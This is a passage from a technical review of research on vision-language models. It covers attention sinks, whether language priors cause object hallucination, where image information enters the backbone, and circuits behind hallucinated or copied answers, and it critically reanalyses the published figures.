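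The edit can reduce accuracy in some models. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 68% to 61% on V\* and by 13 to 14 points on HR-Bench. In layer 2, the edit had turned ordinary tokens into a new sink. Leaving the first quarter of the layers unedited brought accuracy on V\* almost back to normal.

Sinks can do harm even when the model ignores them, because other methods rely on the attention map. Zhang, Martin and colleagues used the map to choose which part of the image to give the model again at higher resolution. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the chosen part missed the relevant object 78% of the time with the original map and 10% with the edited one.

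### Gemma-4, where the sinks do matter

Most layers of Gemma-4 use a sliding window, so each position can attend only to a limited number of positions before it. When the image takes up about 1,080 tokens, the question tokens in these layers can't attend to the text sink at the start of the prompt. A few image tokens receive most of the image attention in the sliding-window layers, but this doesn't happen in the layers with full attention.

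The experimenters reduced the image to 261 tokens so that the whole prompt would fit in the window. The text before the image then received 37% to 49% of the question's attention in these layers, up from almost nothing, and the strongest image token lost at least two thirds of its attention. They conclude that the image sinks replace a text sink that the model can't reach. But the text sink gained little, because the attention spread over the text before the image. The smaller image was also less detailed, so the window may not be the only cause of the shift.

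Gemma-4's sinks have values of ordinary size and dominate the output of their attention layers. Editing the keys barely reduced the attention the sinks received, but it changed some of the answers. The finding that models do not use their sinks therefore holds for four of the seven models that have sinks, and three of those four have Qwen3 backbones.

### Does the backbone decide which models have sinks?

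Zhang, Martin and colleagues think the language backbone largely determines how much image attention goes to sinks. Their clearest case is a pair of models with the same vision encoder. Sinks receive 2% of the image attention in InternVL3-8B, which has a Qwen2.5 backbone, and 24% in InternVL3.5-8B, which has a Qwen3 backbone. On HR-Bench, the shares are 7% and 41% for one set of images, and 4% and 28% for another. Both models divide images in the same way, so the number of image tokens doesn't explain the difference.

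Other differences between InternVL3 and InternVL3.5 might matter. The Qwen2.5 backbone has 28 layers and the Qwen3 backbone has 36. InternVL3.5 ran with a system prompt that switches on its reasoning mode, and Zhang, Martin and colleagues note that their measurements depend on the prompt. The text sink is the first token in InternVL3.5 but a line break in the system prompt in InternVL3. The developers may also have changed the training data and recipe, including any further training of the encoder.

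The rest of the table suggests that the backbone only partly explains how strong the sinks are. Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B both have a 36-layer Qwen3 backbone, yet their sinks receive 66% and 24% of the image attention, respectively. That 42-point gap is larger than the 22-point gap between the two InternVL models. Size matters too, since the 2B versions of both Qwen3-based families have much weaker sinks than the larger versions.

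A grid like the one in LatentLens would be a better test. Its backbones stayed frozen, so it could also show whether a backbone that was never trained on images already turns some image tokens into sinks.

Position may influence which tokens become sinks. The 2026 paper *Mind the Spike* attributes visual sinks to massive activations and the way rotary encoding weakens attention over distance. Distance alone would favour a band of tokens close to the question, as Endo and colleagues found with FastV, so it can't explain why a few isolated tokens receive hundreds of times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly. But Pixtral's single sink always occupies the same place in the grid, which suggests that position plays some part in that model.

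### Why counts of sinks are hard to compare

The number of sinks depends on the threshold, and a threshold of 100 times the even share is a different fraction of the image attention in models with different numbers of image tokens. With $n$ image tokens, the even share is $1/n$, so a sink needs at least $100/n$ of the image attention. At most $n/100$ tokens can reach that level at once.

| Image tokens | Share of image attention needed | Most sinks possible |
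|---|---|---|
| 64 | More than 100% | 0 |
| 261 | 38.3% | 2 |
| 576 | 17.4% | 5 |
| 1,080 | 9.3% | 10 |
| 4,000 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 12,194 | 0.8% | 121 |

A token with 10% of the image attention is a sink in a model with 4,000 image tokens but not in LLaVA-1.5, which has 576. A model with 64 image tokens can't have any sinks under this definition.

Dividing a token's attention by the even share, which is what each image token would get if attention were uniform, works for ordinary tokens but can mislead for sinks, because their share may not shrink as the number of tokens grows. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the strongest token received 1,259 times the even share on V\*, with about 3,300 tokens per image, and 4,626 times on a set of HR-Bench images, with 12,194 tokens per image. Both figures correspond to about 38% of the image attention. The average number of sinks rose from 3.9 to 6.1, but their combined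 share rose only from 66% to 69%.

Gemma-4-E2B shows the same problem in reverse. When the experimenters shrank the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, the strongest token's share of the image attention hardly changed, from 37% to 35%. But its multiple of the even share fell from about 400 to about 91, below the threshold. Zhang, Martin and colleagues warn against comparing these counts across image sizes.

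Image tokens can also receive high attention because they are relevant to the question. In InternVL3-8B, 85% of the image tokens above the threshold in the upper half of the backbone were on the object the question asked about. The definition excludes these tokens, but applying it requires a box around the object, which V\* provides and most benchmarks don't.

A comparison between models should report the number of image tokens and the shares of image attention that the top one and top five receive. Repeating the measurement with an unrelated question would show which of these top tokens attract attention regardless of the question.

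### Do sinks carry information?

The three main studies seem to disagree, but they tested different tokens in different ways.

| | Kang, Kim and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Zhang, Martin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a sink | Extreme values in the text sink's dimensions | A large vector in the encoder's output | At least 100 times the even share of attention |
| Where the main test took place | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B, InternVL3.5-8B, Pixtral-12B |
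| Intervention | Block attention to the sinks | Use only the sinks, or only the other tokens | Edit the sinks' keys |
| Questions | Whether an object is present | Whole scenes and details | Small details |
| Result | Little change | Sinks help with whole scenes and can hurt with details | Little change |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, sinks that form in the encoder and sinks that form in the backbone have extreme values in different dimensions. The detector that Kang, Kim and colleagues used should therefore mostly find the backbone sinks, which could be empty while the encoder sinks hold a summary of the scene. If the dimensions are as distinct as Luo and colleagues report, the detector probably didn't mix up the two kinds, although they suggest that the earlier study did.

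The redistribution step, however, treats sinks that originate in the encoder as ordinary image tokens, and it gives the most extra attention to tokens that already receive a lot. Some of its benefit may come from extra attention to the tokens that Luo and colleagues consider useful.

Attention levels also differ between the studies. The 1.13% and 1.27% that Luo and colleagues measured in LLaVA-1.5-7B are only about seven times the even share of 0.17%. At those averages, none of the model's sinks would meet the threshold in the ten-model study, though some might in a particular layer.

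The choice of questions probably also explains part of the disagreement. V\* and HR-Bench ask about small details, where a summary of the scene is little help. Luo and colleagues themselves found that sinks don't help with such questions. The key edit also acts only in layers where a token's key resembles the text sink's. In models with a Qwen3 backbone, this happens mostly from the middle of the network on, so the token could have passed on information in earlier layers.

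The October 2024 study of LLaVA-1.5-7B is also relevant to sinks that originate in the encoder. The model could still identify nearly all objects without the image tokens that had unusually large vectors. This doesn't contradict Luo and colleagues, because the questions weren't about the scene as a whole.

It is also unclear whether redistributing attention helps in newer models. Zhang, Martin and colleagues tried moving the image sinks' attention to the rest of the image in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. Attention to the relevant object doubled or tripled in some cases, but accuracy on V\* stayed the same. They did not redistribute the text sink's attention, so this was not a full replication. In *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes*, Zhang, Quan and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach, strengthening image sinks in the early layers to reduce hallucination.

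A researcher could settle the question by applying all three definitions to the same tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They could then replace the tokens each definition picks out with average image tokens before the backbone, and do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens as a control, to measure what the model loses without each group. The test questions should cover both whole scenes and small details, and exclude any that the model can answer without an image.

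## Whether language priors cause object hallucination

Vision-language models sometimes report objects that are not in the picture, and a common explanation is that the language prior overrides the image. *NoLan* (Ren, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a related counting example. LLaVA-1.5-13B answers "seven" when shown a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, and it gives the same answer without the picture.

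The claim that language priors cause object hallucination is hard to disprove if it only means that wrong answers are plausible text. A testable version is that the backbone has enough visual information to answer correctly, but the model still gives the answer that text statistics favour. Errors then fall into four kinds, depending on whether each part of this claim holds.

| | Without the image, the model prefers the same wrong answer | Without the image, the model prefers the correct answer |
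|---|---|---|
| Correct information reaches the backbone | Override: the prior wins against usable evidence | The backbone misreads the evidence it has |
| Correct information does not reach the backbone | Guess: the prior fills a gap | The encoder or connector supplies misleading information |

Only overrides support the hypothesis, because a better encoder could prevent guesses. Both produce the same output, so an experiment that measures only outputs can't distinguish them.

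### POPE, CHAIR and the answer without an image

POPE tests models with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there an apple in the image?" Its questions about absent objects come in three versions. The random version uses any absent object, the popular version uses absent objects that are frequent in the whole dataset, and the adversarial version uses absent objects that most often appear with the objects in the picture. For a picture of a table with a plate and a fork, an adversarial question might be about a knife. If a model does worse on the adversarial version, learned associations between objects probably affect its answers. But it could have learned those associations from pictures as well as from text.

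POPE accuracy also doesn't distinguish hallucinations, where the model answers "yes" for an absent object, from omissions, where it answers "no" for a present one.

CHAIR checks captions against the objects labelled in the image. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_S=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

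In *EAZY*, Che, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B to describe 500 COCO images in detail. About one in seven of the objects it mentioned was invented (14.4% on the first measure), and about half the captions contained at least one invented object (49.6% on the second). A model can lower both scores by saying less, so a comparison should also report caption length and how many real objects the captions mention.

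The usual estimate of the prior is the answer the same model gives without the image. For POPE, this estimate misses the expectations that the adversarial version targets, such as that a table makes a knife likely, because the text-only question doesn't mention the table. These expectations form a context-dependent prior, which affects the answer only once the model has recognised something else in the image. This is less of a problem for captions, because the words already written ("a plate and a fork") supply the context.

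### Can the encoder see what the full model gets wrong?

Ren and colleagues tested the first part of the hypothesis on LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder. They used COCO questions that the full model had answered wrongly in the random version of POPE. CLIP was trained with a text encoder, so they could turn each question into "A photo of a [object]" and use its similarity to the image to decide whether the object was there. CLIP scored 83.0% accuracy, 83.7% precision (the share of its "present" answers that were right) and 98.3% recall (the share of present objects it found). Ren and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the objects and that hallucination comes mainly from the language side.

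The numbers don't support that conclusion well. Let $q$ be the share of these questions where the object is present, $r$ the recall and $p$ the precision. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=1-q\left[(1-r)+\frac{r(1-p)}{p}\right]$$

Inserting the three scores gives $0.830\approx 1-0.208\,q$, so $q$ is about 0.82. Answering "present" every time would therefore have scored 82%, one point less than CLIP did. CLIP answered "present" to about 96% of the questions and rejected only about 15% of the absent objects.

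This calculation assumes that a positive answer means "present", as is usual for POPE. If so, about 82% of the errors were omissions, and CLIP did badly on the 18% that were hallucinations in the strict sense. If the labels were reversed, always answering "absent" would score 82%, so the accuracy would be just as uninformative. A better test would report accuracy on present and absent objects separately, or use a measure such as AUC that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

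Testing CLIP alone has other limits. CLIP compares text with one summary vector for the whole image, whereas LLaVA's backbone receives 576 patch vectors through a connector, so information in the summary may not reach the backbone. A result for CLIP also doesn't carry over to other encoders. DINOv2, for instance, has no matching text encoder and would need a trained probe. *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues that CLIP itself contributes to hallucination, because it can often match pictures with captions without capturing fine detail.

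Ren and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, to compare LLaVA-1.5-7B's output probabilities with those of its backbone given only the text. The divergence averaged 0.28 when the model answered correctly and 0.11 when it didn't, so the image changed the output less on wrong answers. This would happen if the language prior overrode what the model saw, but also if the model were guessing, since an image that supplies little information leaves the output close to the prior.

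The third piece of evidence is a correction. With $l_m$ for the scores of the possible next words with the image and $l_u$ for the scores without it, NoLan chooses the next word from

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big[l_m+\alpha(l_m-l_u)\big]$$

The simple version sets $\alpha$ to 1. The adaptive version varies it between 0.8 and 1.6 and uses larger values when the two outputs are similar. NoLan raised POPE accuracy by up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and up to 7.21 for Qwen-VL-7B.

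Suppose "no" leads "yes" by 0.2 with the image and by 1.0 without it. With $\alpha=1$, the corrected lead is $2\times0.2-1.0=-0.6$, so the answer becomes "yes". The correction pushes answers away from whatever the model prefers without an image. If LLaVA-1.5 tends to say "no" without an image, NoLan would turn many omissions into correct answers even if no language prior had overridden the visual evidence. A useful control would shift the balance between "yes" and "no" by the same amount on every question.

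Huang (2026) argues more generally, in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, that a contrast between two runs depends on everything the weaker run has lost, which may include ordinary competence as well as the unwanted bias. An improvement therefore shows that the contrast helped, but not what caused the original error.

### Misleading image regions

Che and colleagues looked for the cause of hallucination in the image. They first checked where LLaVA-1.5 attends when it writes the name of an object that is present. Between layers 10 and 25 of 32, more than 55% of the image attention fell inside the box around that object, with a peak at layer 15. When the model named an object that wasn't there, its attention at layer 15 often went to a similar object. It attended mainly to a microwave when it wrote "television", to a black notebook for "laptop", and to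 papayas and kiwis for "apples".

They then collected 200 COCO images on which LLaVA-1.5 reliably hallucinated, with 284 invented objects among them. For each invented object, they zeroed the five image tokens that received the most attention and had the model generate a new description. This removed 74% of the invented objects. Zeroing eight tokens removed about 80% of the invented objects but only about 10% of the real ones.

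Replacing the same tokens with an average image token removed 67%, and using random image tokens removed 63%, so the zeros themselves explain only a small part of the effect. But these controls all change the same positions. Zeroing five unrelated tokens would show how many invented objects disappear after any disturbance of similar size.

The method also helped on ordinary images. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.6% to 38.8% in LLaVA-1.5, from 55.8% to 26.6% in Shikra and from 32.8% to 26.8% in LLaVA-NeXT. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 scored 84.97%, barely above its 84.66% with beam search, a standard decoding method that tracks several candidate answers at once.

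Zeroing the same regions in the original image, in the encoder's output or at the backbone's input worked about equally well. Che and colleagues infer that the encoder and connector contribute little to the problem. But erasing a region from the original image removes the trigger for every later part of the model, so the experiment can't show which part went wrong.

### How noise divided the causes

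To estimate how much language priors contribute, Che and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the 200 images. They chose 300 noise steps, enough to remove most of the visual information while leaving the model able to write sensible text. They reasoned that if the model still mentions an invented object after noise is added, that mention depends little on the image.

1. They found that 20% of the invented objects were stable under noise, and attributed the other 80% to visual bias.
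2. Among the stable ones, 43% also survived the removal of the most attended image tokens. They attributed these to language priors, which gives $0.20\times0.43=8.6\%$.
3. They assigned the remaining 11.4% to other causes.

The method probably undercounts priors because it misses those that depend on context. In another of the paper's examples, the model attended entirely to a baseball when it invented a "baseball glove". A baseball doesn't look much like a glove, but the two often occur together, so the model may have recognised the ball correctly and added the glove by association. When noise hides the ball, the model no longer mentions the glove, so the method counts the error as visual bias.

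Another problem is how Che and colleagues count new hallucinations. They note that noise strengthens the influence of language priors, and most of the objects hallucinated under noise were new. Their statement that 20% of "all" hallucinated objects were stable could refer either to the original 284 or to every object the model hallucinated in the noisy images. On the second reading, the other 80% would be objects the model hallucinated when it had little visual information, as we would expect if language priors were strong.

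Even on the first reading, 8.6% is only about 24 objects from one model. The 11.4% assigned to other causes also survived the noise, so priors could account for up to 20% under a less strict rule. Noise also shortens descriptions, which makes objects disappear for reasons unrelated to visual bias. The estimate for priors may also be too high, because coarse shapes can survive 300 steps of noise, and an object that depends on them would wrongly count as stable.

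One way to measure context-dependent priors is to give the backbone a correct written list of the objects in the picture and ask it to write the description from that list. If the list includes a baseball and the backbone adds a glove, text statistics are enough to produce the error. If it doesn't add one, something about the picture probably contributed to the error.

### The layer where the image begins to matter

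In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) measured the image's influence inside the backbone. They ran each question with and without its image and recorded the hidden state at the last position after every layer. They then divided the questions into those where removing the image changed the answer and those where it didn't.

In the early layers, the distance between the two hidden states was similar for both groups. From some layer on, it was clearly larger for questions whose answer depended on the image. Long and colleagues call this layer $l^*$ the visual integration point. For a backbone with $L$ layers, they define total visual integration as the average distance from that point on:

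$$\text{TVI}=\frac{1}{L-l^*+1}\sum_{l=l^*}^{L} d\big(z^{l}_{\text{with image}},\,z^{l}_{\text{without image}}\big)$$

Here $z^l$ is the last position's hidden state after layer $l$, and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point the same way. A low value means the image hardly changed the later states, which Long and colleagues interpret as a strong language prior.

| Model | Visual integration point | Layers | Normalised depth |
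|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 9 | 32 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 12 | 40 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna-7B | 12 | 32 | 0.38 |
| Eagle2.5-8B | 15 | 28 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-Qwen2-7B | 15 | 28 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26 | 48 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35 | 62 | 0.56 |
| InternVL3-8B | 16 | 28 | 0.57 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 20 | 34 | 0.59 |
| SmolVLM | 15 | 24 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18 | 28 | 0.64 |

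These layers are approximate, because Long and colleagues chose them by looking at the curves. An automatic rule chose layer 16 instead of 20 for Gemma-3-4B and, on one dataset, layer 20 instead of 16 for InternVL3-8B. For LLaVA-1.5, the paper gives layer 9 in one place and about layer 12 in another. These differences are 0.09 to 0.14 of the depth, much less than the range from 0.28 to 0.64.

All the models have such a point, but its depth varies between them. An intervention on the middle fifth of the layers would come after the point in LLaVA-1.5 and before it in Qwen2.5-VL. The three models with the earliest points all have Llama-type backbones. Llama-3.2-Vision receives image information through cross-attention, yet its point is at almost the same relative depth as LLaVA-1.5's. This suggests that the backbone matters more than the fusion design, although no two models in the table differ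 only in their backbone.

The existence of a visual integration point is also less surprising than it sounds, because the groups are defined by whether the answer changed, and a changed answer requires a different final state. The groups are therefore almost guaranteed to separate somewhat near the end, and the informative result is where the separation begins. As a check, Long and colleagues built a second comparison group from general-knowledge questions, each paired with an irrelevant picture. TVI was lower for these than for ordinary visual questions, as expected, but in Qwen2.5-VL-7B the difference was reversed before the integration point.

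TVI predicted correct answers fairly well on VLind-Bench, a set of questions about pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as one of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its rank correlation with correctness was 0.72, against 0.30 for the change in the output and 0.09 for attention to the image. For InternVL3-8B on ViLP, another benchmark designed to provoke language priors, TVI did only slightly better than the change in the output, with a correlation of 0.57 against 0.56.

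A high correlation is to be expected on VLind-Bench, because Long and colleagues converted its statements into questions whose correct answer was always "yes", while common knowledge suggests "no". A model could hardly answer these questions correctly unless the image changed the model's state. The same measure might predict much less on POPE, where the image often confirms what the model already expects.

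TVI can also rise without much gain in accuracy. When Long and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL-7B attend more to the image, TVI nearly quadrupled, from 0.038 to 0.144, but accuracy rose only from 50.0% to 52.3%. TVI measures how much the image changes the model's state, and that change can be irrelevant or wrong.

### Does the backbone's tuning change hallucination?

If text statistics cause hallucination, changing the backbone's training on text should change how often the model hallucinates. The matched Llama-2 and Vicuna models that Karamcheti and colleagues trained are only weak evidence about this. The impression that the Vicuna version hallucinated more comes from example answers rather than a count, and its longer answers gave it more chances to mention something that isn't there.

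Even a measured difference between the backbones would be weak evidence about priors learned in pretraining, because both were pretrained on the same text. The comparison tests the effect of chat training, which could increase hallucination by encouraging more detailed answers. Counting invented objects in captions of equal length would show whether longer answers account for the difference.

*Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (2025) tests hallucination more directly. It compares vision-language models whose backbones had standard instruction tuning with models whose backbones were tuned using a method called CINGS. Both sets go through the same two-stage training on LLaVA's image-text data and are then tested on POPE and three other hallucination benchmarks. Any consistent difference between the two sets must come from how the backbones were tuned on text. That difference could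 still reflect better use of the input in general rather than weaker priors, so the models would also have to answer the same questions without images to separate the two explanations.

Long and colleagues examined checkpoints from LLaVA-1.5's training and found that the visual integration point stayed at about the same layer throughout visual instruction tuning, while TVI rose. The location may therefore be largely settled before this stage, whereas the strength of the image's influence still changes during it.

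### Overrides in newer models

*When Words Speak Louder Than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing both parts of the hypothesis. The researchers gave five models a picture and a caption with a missing word. For example, a picture of women playing soccer and men playing volleyball had the caption "Some women are playing __ on the beach". This creates the same kind of conflict between text and image as object hallucination, but it isn't object hallucination because both games are in the picture.

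They selected captions that the model completed wrongly without the picture. They called a case biased if the model kept the same wrong word after seeing the picture, and unbiased if it corrected the word. They then used separate questions to test what the model could recognise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for biased and then for unbiased cases.

| Model | Is soccer being played? | Are the women playing soccer? | Are the women playing volleyball? |
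|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.9 / 98.7 | 87.5 / 94.4 | 16.1 / 59.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.1 / 78.2 | 74.4 / 89.4 | 25.6 / 57.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 86.4 / 93.9 | 88.6 / 95.8 | 25.0 / 52.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 83.8 / 95.4 | 83.8 / 97.5 | 29.7 / 61.1 |

In the first two columns, the models usually confirmed the correct content even when they completed the caption wrongly. This is weaker evidence of overrides than it looks, because the correct answer is always "yes" in those columns and always "no" in the third. A model that tends to answer "yes" to any question would produce the same pattern even if it saw little of the picture. Adding questions about a sport that appears nowhere in the picture would reveal this tendency.

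The cases where a model answered all these questions correctly are more convincing, because the model also had to reject the false alternative. In those cases, the five models completed 90% to 98% of the captions correctly. The few remaining errors are the best candidates for overrides.

They were slightly more common when the prior was very strong. Fang and colleagues measured the strength of the prior by how much the model preferred its own text-only word to the correct one:

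$$p_{\text{ling}}=\frac{P(\text{text-only word})}{P(\text{text-only word})+P(\text{correct word})}$$

Every model's accuracy was lower, by 1.8 to 7.8 points, when this score was at least 0.99. For the five models combined, the reported percentages work out to about 20 errors in 409 cases with a weaker prior (4.9%) and 97 in 1,246 with a stronger one (7.8%). No single model's difference is clearly larger than chance, and the pooled cases are not independent because all five models answered questions from the same set.

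Fang and colleagues also changed the prior directly. They reworded captions to weaken the text-only preference without changing the described content, for example by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her". In the pairs they constructed, this could change the completed word even though the model still answered the recognition questions correctly. They chose the pairs to show that such cases exist, so the pairs don't indicate how common overrides are. Rewording also changes more than the prior, and they don't claim that the prior is the only cause.

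Larger models seem better at relying on the image when a caption is misleading. Gemma 3 12B answered all the recognition questions correctly in 935 cases, and the 4B version did so in 193. If object hallucination follows the same pattern, results from LLaVA-1.5 may overstate how often language priors override usable visual evidence in newer models.

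## Hallucination components compared across models

If a language prior can override visual evidence, some part of the backbone must carry out the override, and researchers can check whether different models use the same part. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) searched five models and report that each has one group of components that grounds answers in the image and another that drives hallucination.

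### Sorting components by their effects

The five models are Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B. Four of them join image tokens to the text sequence and only Llama-3.2-Vision uses cross-attention, so the comparison covers two fusion designs, although the paper counts four ways of integrating images.

Each model answered 1,000 questions from the adversarial version of POPE. It hallucinated on 12.6% to 15.9% of them, which gives 126 to 159 errors per model. The experimenters then measured how much each attention block and each feed-forward block contributed:

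1. They ran the model on the clear image and stored every block's output.
2. They ran it again with strong Gaussian noise on all image tokens, which lowered accuracy to chance.
3. They repeated the noisy run with one block's output restored from the clear run.

The indirect effect of a block is

$$\mathrm{IE}=\Delta_{\text{restored}}-\Delta_{\text{noisy}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the score of the correct answer minus the score of the wrong one. For each block, they compared the effects on correctly answered questions with those on hallucinated ones. They kept a block if the two averages differed significantly, after correction for multiple tests, and by more than 0.3 standard deviations. Blocks with a larger effect on correct answers went into the grounding group, and blocks with a larger effect on hallucinated answers into the hallucination group.

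| Model | Blocks tested | Grounding | Hallucination | Depth of the three strongest grounding blocks | Depth of the three strongest hallucination blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 72 | 14 | 12 | 0%, 66%, 94% | 91%, 97%, 100% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 64 | 18 | 30 | 55%, 58%, 65% | 23%, 39%, 100% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 80 | 11 | 20 | 3%, 8%, 31% | 18%, 41%, 49% |
| InternVL3-8B | 56 | 21 | 6 | 70%, 74%, 81% | 0%, 33%, 100% |
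| InternVL3-14B | 96 | 29 | 16 | 0%, 68%, 74% | 4%, 9%, 32% |

The groups are large. In LLaVA-v1.6, three quarters of all blocks belong to one or the other.

### How much the method builds in

A rule that sorts blocks by the sign of a difference between two averages will usually produce two groups, so finding two groups in every model is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

The second main finding is that the effect of restoring a grounding block changes sign when the model hallucinates. On a separately drawn set of 400 questions, restoring a block raised the correct answer's lead by 0.13 to 1.59 on average when the model had answered correctly, and lowered it by 0.07 to 1.08 when the model had hallucinated. The sign changed in all five models. Liu, Zhong and colleagues suggest that language priors redirect what the grounding blocks encode.

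The sign could also change even if a block does the same thing in both cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the noisy run favours neither answer, and that the clear image moves $\Delta$ to +3 on a correctly answered question and to −2 on a hallucinated one. A block that passes on a tenth of the clear run's result then has an effect of +0.3 in the first case and −0.2 in the second. The paper notes that restoring a grounding block pulls the noisy run towards the clear run's answer, which is wrong when the model hallucinated.

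The hallucination group held up less well on the 400 questions. Its blocks again had significantly larger effects on hallucinated answers in LLaVA-v1.6, Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-14B, but not in Qwen3-VL or InternVL3-8B. The block selection used normalised effects but this comparison used raw ones, so it isn't an exact replication.

The paper also describes both groups as redundant, because the effect of restoring a whole group was on average only 32% of the summed sizes of the individual effects. This ratio can be low without redundancy, because positive and negative effects cancel when the blocks are restored together but not when only their sizes are added. In Llama-3.2-Vision, 61% of the grounding effects on correctly answered questions were positive. If all effects were equally large and simply added up, the ratio would be $0.61-0.39=0.22$, which is the value the experimenters measured.

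### Do the depth profiles match?

The depth of the two groups is more informative, because the selection rule ignores depth. Liu, Zhong and colleagues report that hallucination blocks concentrate in the early layers and at the two ends of the backbone, and grounding blocks in the middle and late layers. The strongest blocks only partly fit this pattern. In Llama-3.2-Vision, the three strongest grounding blocks are all in the first third of the backbone, and in Qwen3-VL the strongest grounding block is in the first layer.

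The coarse pattern did not differ significantly in any of the six pairs of models tested. With 26 to 48 selected blocks per model, these tests can easily miss a real difference, so the results are compatible with a shared pattern but don't establish one.

The models' profiles do not match layer by layer. After the researchers normalised depth, the correlations between profiles ranged from −0.33 to +0.24. Two pairs had near-zero correlations that the researchers called negligible, and InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-Vision had clearly opposed profiles. The two InternVL3 models were no more alike than models from different families. Testing the same model on a second set of questions would show how high these correlations could be at best.

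They infer that the shared organisation develops during training and does not come from a particular architecture or backbone. But they examined only finished models, which differ in training data as well as in design, so the evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### What suppression changes

To test causality, the experimenters multiplied the outputs of the hallucination blocks by 0.25 in Qwen3-VL and by 0.5 in the other four models. In LLaVA-v1.6, they scaled down only the ten strongest blocks, because scaling down all 30 lowered accuracy by nine points.

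The paper reports accuracy and the hallucination rate, the share of absent objects that the model claims to see. Half of the questions appear to concern absent objects, so the share of present objects that the model misses follows from

$$\text{missed}=2\,(1-\text{accuracy})-\text{hallucination rate}$$

| Model | Hallucination rate | Relative reduction | Accuracy | Present objects missed (calculated) |
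|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4% → 4.0% | 52% | 88.2% → 87.2% | 15% → 22% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0% → 3.0% | 40% | 88.5% → 88.5% | 18% → 20% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4% → 4.4% | 76% | 84.8% → 84.6% | 12% → 26% |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6% → 5.6% | 64% | 88.4% → 86.4% | 8% → 22% |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5% → 9.0% | 42% | 88.0% → 87.8% | 9% → 15% |

Hallucinations fell in every model, but omissions rose by a similar amount or more. The intervention mainly made the models answer "no" more often and did not make them better at telling present objects from absent ones. The paper describes a rival method's drop in recall (the share of present objects found) from 0.94 to 0.78 as an over-correction, but by the calculation above, the paper's own method lowers recall in InternVL3-8B from 0.92 to 0.78.

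The choice of blocks still matters. Scaling the same number of randomly chosen blocks increased hallucination by 0.7 to 7.2 points, so suppression alone does not push the models towards answering "no". The experimenters ran this control only in Qwen3-VL, Llama-3.2-Vision and InternVL3-8B. The size of the reductions is also uncertain. The paper reports that the scaling factors were chosen on 100 questions and tested on 400 others, but the percentages for these three models are consistent with 500 questions but not 400, so they may include the 100 used to choose the factors. In LLaVA-v1.6, the 40% reduction is a drop from ten false claims to six.

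The experimenters also suppressed the grounding blocks. Switching them off completely reduced accuracy to chance in all five models, which the paper contrasts with the small loss from suppressing the hallucination blocks. The comparison is uneven because the reported results for the hallucination blocks come from weaker suppression. Halving the grounding blocks' outputs changed accuracy by no more than two points. In InternVL3-14B, it even lowered the hallucination rate from 20% to 8%, although the test covered only 50 absent objects.

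On AMBER, a benchmark that includes questions about attributes and relations, the same settings reduced hallucinations about relations by 36% to 47% in three models, but noticeably reduced those about attributes in only two. This unevenness suggests that the settings do more than push all answers equally towards "no". But "no" is the correct answer to every AMBER question used, so the test can't show whether the settings also make models newly deny things that are present.

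### Copying a false number from the prompt

Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, studied a different error, in which the model copies a false number from the prompt. They took pictures whose objects the model could count correctly, then asked it to describe more objects than there were, such as four waterlilies in a picture of three. The experiment therefore tests copying, not the statistical expectations that make up a language prior.

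The models usually gave the true number when a picture showed two to four objects, but with more objects they repeated the false number in up to 80% to 90% of cases. Some described 59 cats in a picture that showed nine.

To find the attention heads responsible, the experimenters replaced one head's output at every position with its average over all positions. They ranked the heads by how often this changed the answer from the false number to the true one, and then removed the top heads together. They also removed these heads on prompts that named a false colour.

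| | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Janus-Pro-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | Qwen2 | Qwen2 | DeepSeek-LLM |
| Heads removed | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Repeats the false number | 43% → 1% | 57% → 3% | 64% → 10% |
| Same, with random heads from the same layers removed | 43% → 38% | 57% → 55% | 64% → 58% |
| Gives the true number | 46% → 78% | 38% → 71% | 31% → 71% |
| Repeats the false colour | 99% → 5% | 80% → 20% | 85% → 45% |

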